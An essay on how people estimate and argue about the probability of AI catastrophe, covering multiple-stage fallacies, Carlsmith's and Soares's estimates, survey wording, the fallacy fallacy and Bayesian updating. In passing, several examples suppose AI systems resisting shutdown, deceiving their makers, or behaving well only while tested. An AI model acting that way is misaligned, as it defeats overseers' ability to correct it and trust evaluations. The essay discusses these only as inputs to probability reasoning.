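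Reassuring stories also depend on several steps. Eric Schmidt replied to Musk and Hawking that humans would notice the trouble and turn the computers off. For that to work, people have to notice in time, agree that the trouble is serious, still have control of the switch and use it everywhere the system is running. If each of these is 90% likely given the ones before, the plan has a 66% chance of working. Yudkowsky warns against detailed reassurances because the failure of any one part could be fatal.

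### Too many steps

Yudkowsky calls the opposite mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

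Multiplying is correct as long as each probability is conditional, which means that it assumes all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. The hard part is imagining how different the world would look if the early steps had already happened.

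Suppose a company has three safeguards against an AI catastrophe, and you think the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful company each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, and in a careless one each has a 90% chance, independently of the others. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing as far as you know, and multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%. But if one safeguard fails, the company is probably careless, so the chance that the next one fails rises to 82%. If that one fails too, the chance that the last one fails rises to 89%. The probability that all three fail is therefore 36.5%, almost three times the simple product.

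Yudkowsky also thinks that people tend to assign middling probabilities, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. They hesitate to say that a late step is 95% likely, even when it would be that likely once the earlier steps had happened. With enough steps, this habit can bring the estimated probability of almost anything close to zero, and someone who wants a low number will be tempted to add more steps.

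This may not deserve to be called a fallacy. Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people's bodies so that future doctors can revive them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone condemned it. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time. Yudkowsky discussed Silver's forecast after it had gone badly, and a fair test would also count the forecasts in which many steps gave a low number and the event didn't happen.

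### Several routes to the same end

A long chain of steps can also mislead people when the outcome doesn't need that particular chain. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by five independent routes, each with a 10% chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 41%. Yudkowsky cites research showing that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen and overestimate the chance that all of them will. He also quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who noticed that lawyers summing up a case avoid saying "either this or that", although such claims are more probable than a single detailed account.

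But the 41% depends on the routes being independent. If all five require an AI that can deceive its makers, and any such AI would make all five routes possible, the total is still 10%. A worried person can inflate an estimate by treating overlapping routes as independent, much as a skeptic can shrink one by listing extra steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, made one of the most careful attempts to estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power over humans would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, using six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's estimate was much too low and gave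 his own quick numbers for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that would seek power but looks attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
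| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith regards his 5% as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his six premises are false. He would add a percentage point or two for that. He says his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% with his mood and what he has been thinking about. He also says that low and high guesses for the premises give estimates from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.

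Soares worries that the original 5% is "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". He argues that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about each step, six steps will pull the answer toward 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) and three steps toward 1 in 8 (12.5%). Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and also tried the argument with three premises, which again gave about 5%. This is some evidence that the number of steps did not determine his answer, but it isn't an independent check, because he already had the six-premise answer in mind and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

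Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of ways in which humanity could be fine, and got a 95% chance that it would be. Soares rightly objects that this can't reveal the problem, because survival still needs only one premise to fail, so the same hesitation about extreme numbers would now make survival look too likely. He suggests listing what survival needs instead. Someone might say it needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which together give a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without all three, since even researchers who weren't very competent might solve an easy problem. His own six premises are harder to do without. He thinks nearly any story about this kind of catastrophe implies the last three, and that most involve the other three as well.

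Carlsmith is also right that some arguments need many things to be true. His example is the prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, and multiplying the probabilities is appropriate there. Skeptics who distrust long arguments have a point for the same reason, but they still have to show that a particular argument needs all its steps. Soares agrees that some arguments are like this, so he and Carlsmith disagree mainly about which kind the argument for AI risk is and how closely its steps are linked. Carlsmith partly gave way on one link. He said he had been thinking about revising his fifth premise, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, humanity may be more likely to lose power altogether than he had assumed.

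The number of premises explains little of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and both figures are more than 60 points above Carlsmith's 5%. Soares and Carlsmith disagree mostly about how hard it is to make such AI safe and whether humanity could contain the damage. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his estimate would rise to 27%.

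### The number heard first

An irrelevant number can also change an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then say whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below that number. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, though the number appeared random. In this effect, called anchoring, people start from a number and don't move far enough away from it. According to Yudkowsky, paying people for accuracy doesn't reduce the effect, and people usually deny that the number influenced them.

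Someone who has just heard Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95% may therefore give a higher p(doom) than someone who has just heard LeCun's, even if neither believes the figure they heard. The 2019 skeptic listed anchoring among the causes of belief in AI risk, but a low number can be an anchor too. We can only guess how much anchoring affects p(doom), because people in the wheel experiment were estimating a fact they could have looked up.

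The order of questions can also create an anchor. People asked for a best guess and then a range tend to give too narrow a range, because they start from their guess and stop adjusting as soon as the numbers seem improbable. Someone who says "10%, or maybe between 5% and 15%" may have much less reason for confidence than that range suggests.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), shows how much wording can matter even to experts. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They described the survey only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views on its subject, and offered most of them $50. Of those with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

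Grace and colleagues asked a general question about the long-run effects of AI, and everyone who answered it gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. They also randomly assigned many of these respondents to one of three more direct questions.

| Outcome | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, if AI can do every task better than humans | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
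| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is odd because losing control of AI is just one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable, yet its median is twice as high. Each person saw only one of the direct questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group's answers were inconsistent in the same way as those of the forecasters asked about Poland. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in means, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. Some researchers may also have read the question as telling them to assume that humans can't control AI, in which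 case a higher answer would make sense.

Wording can have much larger effects on people who aren't AI researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. When the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds, the answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training would make them less susceptible, but they didn't test this.

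Other critics objected to what the survey asked and whom it reached. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. The general question in the table includes this assumption, but the wording of the three direct questions doesn't, and their medians are no lower. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. The answers about losing control suggest that specifying a mechanism might have raised the estimates.

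Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the sample for leaving out two conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that senior people would be less likely to reply because they get more email. Since 85% of those invited did not take part, the result depends heavily on whether they would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that they would have, and found none that would change the results much. Even a perfect sample would show only what AI researchers think, and Grace and colleagues say their respondents have no known skill at forecasting.

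### Newer estimates

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in the group's *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published any since. The 5% that people often quote as AI researchers' view is therefore three years old.

The closest thing to a current figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey, which put a different question to a different panel in May and June 2026. It asked experts how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would cause more than 10% of the world's people to die within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts weren't all AI researchers, and a catastrophe on that scale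 might not cause extinction. The 2023 question also counted permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody, so the two figures can't show whether experts have become more or less worried.

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give a lower estimate for a narrower outcome. The current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 their mean estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

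### When two numbers differ

If one colleague says 5% and another says 10%, they may not disagree. Carlsmith's estimate could shift that much with his mood, and the AI researchers' median did shift that much when the question changed. Even one group's answers to one question can be reported as either 5% or 16.2%, which were the researchers' median and mean. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

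Very small probabilities are especially hard to compare. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% are less than a percentage point apart, but the second is a hundred times the first, which could matter a great deal when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Yet Karger's result suggests that when probabilities are this small, ordinary people's answers depend largely on which examples they have just read. Asking two people with such different estimates to compare AI with the same few risks of known size would help show whether they actually disagree.

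A large gap between two surveys may reflect who answered them. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the researchers' question, the median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several reasons for the difference from the researchers' answers, including that people chose to attend, that they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and that AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey. The gap is large, but because it has several possible causes, it doesn't show how much opinion changed over that time.

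Differences between estimates mean more when the same people answer the same question under different assumptions, as when the experts gave 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. If two people gave those figures as their p(doom), they might agree about how dangerous rapid progress would be and disagree only about whether it will happen. Carlsmith's revision is informative for a similar reason, because he kept the same outcome and date, and his new estimate of more than 10% is above the range he had attributed to mood.

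## If an argument about AI risk is fallacious, is its conclusion false?

Soares thought that Carlsmith had reached his 5% risk estimate by a faulty method. If Soares was right, the method gives us no reason to believe that the risk is 5%, but the fault doesn't show that the risk is higher. Soares needed separate reasons to think it was higher, and he gave some. People who catch a mistake in an argument about AI often commit the fallacy fallacy by concluding, without separate reasons, that the claim itself is false.

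### The form of the mistake

Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy* reduces it to two lines: argument A for conclusion C is fallacious, therefore C is false. An extra premise, which people rarely state, can make the reasoning look respectable:

1. If an argument is sound, its conclusion is true.
2. This argument is not sound.
3. Therefore, its conclusion is not true.

Line 1 is correct by definition, and line 2 may be correct too, but line 3 doesn't follow from them. Logicians call this pattern "denying the antecedent", where the antecedent is the "if" part of a conditional sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the formal fallacies, which are invalid because of their form, whatever their subject.

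An argument form is invalid if even one argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. Stone (2012), in *Denying the Antecedent*, takes an example from a logic textbook. The argument is that if Carl embezzled the college funds, he is guilty of a felony, and he didn't embezzle them, so he isn't guilty of a felony. But Carl may have been selling drugs to students at a nearby community college, which is also a felony.

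For more than three centuries, people offered invalid proofs of Fermat's last theorem, and even Andrew Wiles's first attempt contained an error. The theorem is true, so anyone who concluded from one of these failures that it was false was mistaken.

Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy* suggests that people make this mistake because they expect sound and unsound arguments to be opposites in every way. An unsound argument can have a true or a false conclusion, but people may assume its conclusion must be false because a sound argument's conclusion must be true.

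People also make this mistake in reverse. A campaigner who is sure that AI is dangerous may defend a bad argument for that view because she agrees with its conclusion, but the argument is still bad even if the conclusion is true.

### A brother and a sister

Suppose a man tells his sister that AI will wipe out humanity, and his only reason is that it nearly happened in *The Terminator*. She answers that this is science fiction, so AI is safe. She is right to reject his reason, since a film's plot isn't evidence of what machines will do. But appearing in fiction doesn't make an event less likely either. Jules Verne published a novel about a flight to the moon in 1865, and astronauts flew there a little over a century later.

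The brother then reads Eric Schmidt's assurance that humans would turn the computers off, and decides that the critics' reassurances are wishful, so we are doomed. He may be right that Schmidt was being wishful, but that removes only one reason for calm. AI might still never become capable enough to threaten humanity, or it might not resist being turned off, and the flaw in Schmidt's plan doesn't make either less likely.

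Both of them also conclude too much. Even if a bad argument did refute its own conclusion, the sister would have shown only that AI won't kill everyone, not that it is safe, since it could still kill a billion people. The brother would have shown only that AI isn't entirely safe, which hardly anyone disputes, not that we are doomed.

The brother might now accuse his sister of the fallacy fallacy and feel that he has won. He would be right about her argument, but his own claim would have no more support than before.

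### Reversed stupidity

Yudkowsky made a broader version of this point in "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", an essay from 12 December 2007. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, the sun can be shining even if the world's greatest fool says it is, and 2 + 2 = 4 even though Stalin believed it. Even the strongest idea will attract some weak advocates, so refuting them doesn't show that the idea is false.

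A short note with the same title, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, adds that someone who answers true-or-false questions at random will get half of them right. A person who got every answer wrong would be as useful as one who got every answer right, because we could believe the opposite of whatever he said. But he would have to know the answers to get them all wrong, and foolish people aren't that well informed. Most questions about AI also have more than two possible answers. If someone predicts for silly reasons that AI will kill us in 2031, the opposite of his prediction is that it will kill us in some other year or never.

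Yudkowsky later applied the idea to flying saucers. He wrote that the many embarrassing people who believe in them can't be evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. Likewise, embarrassing believers in an AI catastrophe are evidence against it only if we would expect fewer of them in a world where the danger was real.

*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* accepts most of this but finds it too strong. It gives the example of two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The claims sound equally odd, but the second deserves more attention, because Mormons have a religious reason to make the first whether or not it is true. If we then learned that many Mormons also believed in the Zulu connection for religious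 reasons, we should lose interest in that paper too. Our confidence in its claim would fall, but only to what it was before we heard of the paper.

### Working it out with odds

That last point is easier to see in numbers. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or one chance for the claim and nine against it. To take account of new evidence, we multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

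$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. She then reads an argument based on tests in which AI systems resisted being switched off. She thinks such results would have an 80% chance of occurring if AI will cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

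The next day she learns that someone made the results up and nobody ran the tests. The argument is now worthless, so she should go back to 10%. She has no reason to go to zero, because a made-up report is not evidence of how AI systems behave.

If she had instead read a skeptical argument with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, her odds would have fallen to 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%. Refuting that argument would also have returned her to 10%.

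| Arguments she accepts | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The alarming one | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| The skeptical one | 1/4 | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |
| Both | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The last row assumes the two arguments are independent. If she accepts both and someone then refutes the skeptical one, her estimate should rise from 10% to 31%. A refutation can therefore change an estimate a lot, but only by removing what the argument had contributed.

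This matters when people state their starting estimates. If a man's 10% already depends on the argument from the tests, it isn't his starting point. When he learns that the test results were made up, he should divide his odds by 4, which lowers his estimate to 2.7%. A critic who refutes a popular argument can fairly expect people who relied on it to lower their estimates, and complain if they don't, but she can't expect the same of people who never used it.

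### A worthless reason and a false one

The doctor's case would be different if researchers ran the tests properly and found that the systems let people switch them off. She would then know that the reason was false, as well as that the argument was worthless. By her own figures, that result has a 20% chance if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so she should lower her estimate of the risk to 2.7%.

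Stone defends denying the antecedent with cases like this one. Suppose you think Smith would make a good governor because he is honest, has strong family values and has served his community. If you then learn that he is dishonest, you should think him a worse candidate. The discovery doesn't prove that he would be a bad governor, but Stone argues that it is evidence that he would be. Stone also argues that when the reason given for a claim is false, we should often conclude that the claim is probably false.

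In *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, Godden and Zenker (2015) reply that this conclusion needs more information than the argument contains. Withdrawing a reason for a claim only returns our confidence in the claim to what it was before we had the reason. Learning that the reason is false can lower our confidence further, but how much further depends on probabilities that nobody has stated. In their example, you pick six numbers in a lottery that draws six from 49. If your first number doesn't match, your ticket doesn't win. If it does match, denying the antecedent would lead you to conclude that your ticket wins. The match improves your chance from about 1 in 14 million to about 1 in 1.7 million, but you will still almost certainly lose.

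If learning that something is true would make a claim more probable, learning that it is false must make the claim less probable, but the drop can be tiny. Suppose you put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. You also think there is a 1% chance that some company already has a system secretly planning a takeover, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if it does. Proof that no such system exists would take you from 10% to 9.6%. The drop is small because you already thought such a system was unlikely, so that possibility contributed only half a percentage point to your 10%.

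Stone himself says the strength of the inference depends on what other arguments there are. If the death penalty doesn't deter murder, that is some evidence that it isn't justified. But someone can still defend it as deserved punishment, and the evidence is stronger if that defense fails too. Likewise, someone who refuted every step of the argument about AI with the wrong goals would still have to consider the risk that people might use AI to build a biological weapon.

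### When a failed search is evidence

Even if one bad argument for a claim is only weak evidence against it, a long series of them might be stronger evidence. If many clever people have looked for a good argument and failed, perhaps we should start to suspect that there isn't one.

Suppose that a thorough search would find a good argument for a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false. False claims sometimes have good evidence in their favor, as when an innocent man's car was parked outside a bank during a robbery. The chance of finding nothing is then 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so finding nothing lowers a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 3.6% (1 to 27). Finding a good argument would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the probability from 10% to 18%.

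Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses this kind of reasoning against the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Sherlock Holmes noticed that a dog hadn't barked in the night and inferred that the intruder was someone the dog knew. Similarly, the absence of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited. But Stephens says the inference requires that someone looked. If nobody has studied whether a drug has side effects, the lack of reports isn't even slight evidence that it has none.

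The searchers also have to be able to recognize the evidence they are looking for, and there has to be a fair chance that it would be there if the claim were true. Stephens imagines staying at the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. You would then see clean snow whether or not a bear had been there, so the snow would not be evidence either way. Tests of AI systems could have the same problem. If a dangerous system would recognize a test and behave well until it was over, its good behavior would be weak evidence that it was safe.

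Failed proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem meet only some of these conditions. Able people searched hard for centuries, but the eventual proof used twentieth-century mathematics, so earlier searchers had little chance of finding it even though the theorem was true.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how good the search was:

| Search | Chance of finding a good argument if the claim is true | If it is false | 10% becomes, after finding none |
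|---|---|---|---|
| An evening of watching videos | 0.1 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| A thorough search | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.6% |
| One that almost never misses | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

Refuting ten videos about killer robots is something like the first search, even if all ten were terrible. If the videos repeat one another, refuting the tenth adds almost nothing to refuting the first. To get further down the table, a skeptic has to examine the arguments that the best-informed people who worry about AI rely on.

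A commenter on *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* suggested another sign of a good search. If many people badly want to find evidence for a claim and have found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist. That could count against AI risk, since people have worked for two decades to make the case for it. But the two sides disagree about what the search found, and many worried people wouldn't accept that it found little, because they think it turned up good arguments years ago.

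The same reasoning applies to arguments that AI is safe. If able researchers searched hard for a convincing reason to think that very capable AI would be safe, and could expect to find one if it were, their failure to find one would be evidence of danger.

### Arguing from ignorance

People often skip the search and argue from what nobody has shown, which philosophers call the appeal to ignorance. Some say AI won't kill us because nobody has shown that it will, while others say it will because nobody has shown that it's safe.

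Logic textbooks usually treat it as a fallacy to infer a claim from the lack of evidence against it. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, disagree. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a terrible argument, but "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" can be a good one. The drug argument is better if the drug went through tests that would probably have revealed side effects.

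In one of their experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from positive evidence scored 4.53 on average, and arguments from negative evidence scored 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much bigger difference, with arguments from reliable sources scoring 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. The topics included privatizing public transport, so the results don't show how people judge claims about AI, but the participants evidently didn't treat negative evidence as worthless.

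Hahn and colleagues also explain why silence is sometimes strong evidence. A railway timetable is supposed to list every stop, so if it doesn't list Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. But suppose the organizer of a staff picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If everyone has replied, Smith must be coming, but if nobody has replied yet, you have learned nothing. Our knowledge of very capable AI is closer to the second case, since nobody has yet seen how systems far beyond human ability behave.

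### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and he called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

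The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it'll be fine. He asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what would happen, but hardly anyone would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

Alexander tries to find a better argument in what Cowen wrote. One possibility is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its probability is 1%. But the futures needn't be equally likely, and we can make the list as long as we like. The aliens might want to study us, trade for uranium, or give us gingerbread cookies for religious reasons, but listing these possibilities doesn't make us any safer. Another possibility is that we should treat anything unproven as having no chance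 of being true. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that it could spread between people, although nobody had done a study, just as nobody had searched the snow.

Cowen's post also contains a more interesting argument, which Alexander quotes but doesn't answer. Cowen thinks the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how it all holds together. If that is true, people would come up with persuasive stories of catastrophe whether or not one was coming, and the likelihood ratio of such a story would be close to 1. We would then have good reason to give these stories less weight, but that would only return us to our starting probability, and Cowen would still need a reason to think that probability is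 low.

The mirror image of the safe uncertainty fallacy, that we are doomed because the situation is completely uncertain, is just as bad. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* pointed out that if we were radically uncertain about how safe AI is, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Such uncertainty is as much a problem for Yudkowsky's 95% estimate of doom as for LeCun's 0.01%.

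Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is to assign a probability of 50%, for example to the claim that bloxors are greeblic when you don't know what either word means. The rule works for a single meaningless question, but it has the same weakness as counting scenarios. Applied to AI, it would mean assigning 50% to "AI will kill everyone" and also 50% to "AI will kill everyone with a virus", which is only one of the ways it could happen. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI. After thinking about the question a lot, he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, and stressed that this meant extinction probably wouldn't happen.

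### Who has to prove what

Arguments from ignorance often turn into disputes over who has the burden of proof. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) cites the scholar Richard Gaskins, who thinks more and more public argument takes the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Whoever assigns the burden can win this way without offering evidence.

Courts have a good reason to assign a burden of proof. If all the prosecution's arguments fail, the jury should find the defendant not guilty, and Fallacy Files doesn't count this as a fallacy. But a verdict is a decision about what to do with someone. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, because 80% leaves a reasonable doubt, but she can still think he probably did it. Hahn and Oaksford make a similar distinction in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in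 Argumentation* (2007). Courts have to make practical decisions, whereas people in a discussion often just want to know how strongly to believe something, and then it may not matter whether their belief passes a threshold.

For AI, the burden of proof makes sense mainly as a question about policy. *adgeo's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the burden can fall on different people even when the data on AI progress are the same. Someone who wants you to put your savings into AI stocks should show that progress will continue, since you lose the money if it stalls. But if you are deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe, someone who says progress will stall should have to show that, since being wrong would do far more harm. This is a sensible way to decide who should bear the consequences of a mistake, but the chance that progress stalls is the same in both cases. A government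 could require companies to prove that their systems are safe and still think the risk of extinction is 1%.

According to Fallacy Files, we may also reject a very improbable claim, such as a conspiracy theory, when its supporters lack adequate evidence. Many skeptics think the claim of an AI catastrophe belongs in this group. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* replies that the claim that AI could be harmful is not extraordinary. That is easy to accept, but it is a much weaker claim than that AI will probably kill everyone. People can make the idea sound ordinary by saying that a powerful technology might go badly wrong, or extraordinary by saying that a computer program will kill all eight billion of us. Whether the burden of proof falls on the worried side therefore depends on how improbable the exact claim was before considering the evidence, and people disagree about that too.

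### Where the starting probability comes from

The starting probability matters so much because people return to it whenever an argument is refuted, and the refutation doesn't help them decide what it should be. The next table reuses the doctor's two arguments for people with different starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | After accepting only the alarming argument | After accepting only the skeptical one | After refuting both |
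|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 90% |

Someone who starts at 1% and accepts the alarming argument ends up at 3.9%. Someone who starts at 50% and accepts the skeptical argument ends up at 20%, which is still about five times as high. If they then refute both arguments, agreeing on every point, they return to 1% and 50%. Moving the first person from 1% to above 50% would take four independent arguments as strong as the alarming one.

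People often try to get a starting probability from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Alexander shows why this is hard for AI. A skeptic can point out that humanity has survived a hundred major inventions since people began farming, so the base rate of extinction is about 0%. A worried person can answer that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times since *Australopithecus*, and the predecessor died out each time, so the base rate is about 100%. People on LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

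Neither side should use exactly 0% or 100%, because a short record can't rule out a first exception. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one to the number of times something has happened, then dividing by two more than the number of times it could have happened. That gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of list, since neither estimate uses any facts about AI.

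Both lists have obvious faults. No invention on the skeptic's list could make plans of its own, and if one had killed everybody, nobody would be here to list it. No species on the other list designed the one that came after it, and fossils show that some of them coexisted for hundreds of thousands of years. These faults are reasons to trust each list less, but a fault in one doesn't make the other right.

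Some people may do best to stay close to the probability they started with. In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes listening to clever arguments for strange theories of ancient history and refusing to change his mind, even when he can't find the mistake. He argues that this is correct if false arguments sound just as convincing to you as true ones, because then a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who can't judge technical arguments about AI could reasonably do the same, as long as she ignores the reassuring ones too. She would still need a starting probability, and would probably have to get it from other people.

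## If a person is biased about AI risk, should we discount what they say?

Someone who takes her starting probability from other people has to decide whom to believe, and nearly everyone with a well-known view on AI risk has a possible bias. LeCun gave his low figure while working for Meta, Hubinger warns about AI while working for Anthropic, and Yudkowsky has spent most of his career on the danger. How much a possible bias matters depends on whether the person offers an argument or asks us to take their word.

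### Arguments and testimony

An argument gives reasons that other people can check, whereas testimony depends on trust in the speaker. If a known liar shows you a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, you can work through it and accept the result without trusting him. If he tells you there was a fox in your garden last night, his word is your only reason to believe it.

Most statements about AI risk mix argument and testimony. Anyone can check that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. But his 40% for how hard it is to make AI safe is partly a personal judgment, and a reader who can't assess the technical reasons for it is taking his word. If Carlsmith were biased, that reader would have reason to trust the 40% less, though the multiplication would still be correct. Samuel Marks's remark that senior people at Anthropic are more concerned is almost entirely testimony,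 because outsiders can't question the staff.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by how someone came to believe it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who credits the name to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, gives the example of people who attack smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. We have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, so the history of the bans doesn't matter.

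C. S. Lewis called a common version of this mistake "Bulverism". In a 1941 essay he imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father said that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realized that he never needed to refute anyone, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain how the man had become so silly. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis as saying that "Bulverism tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons".

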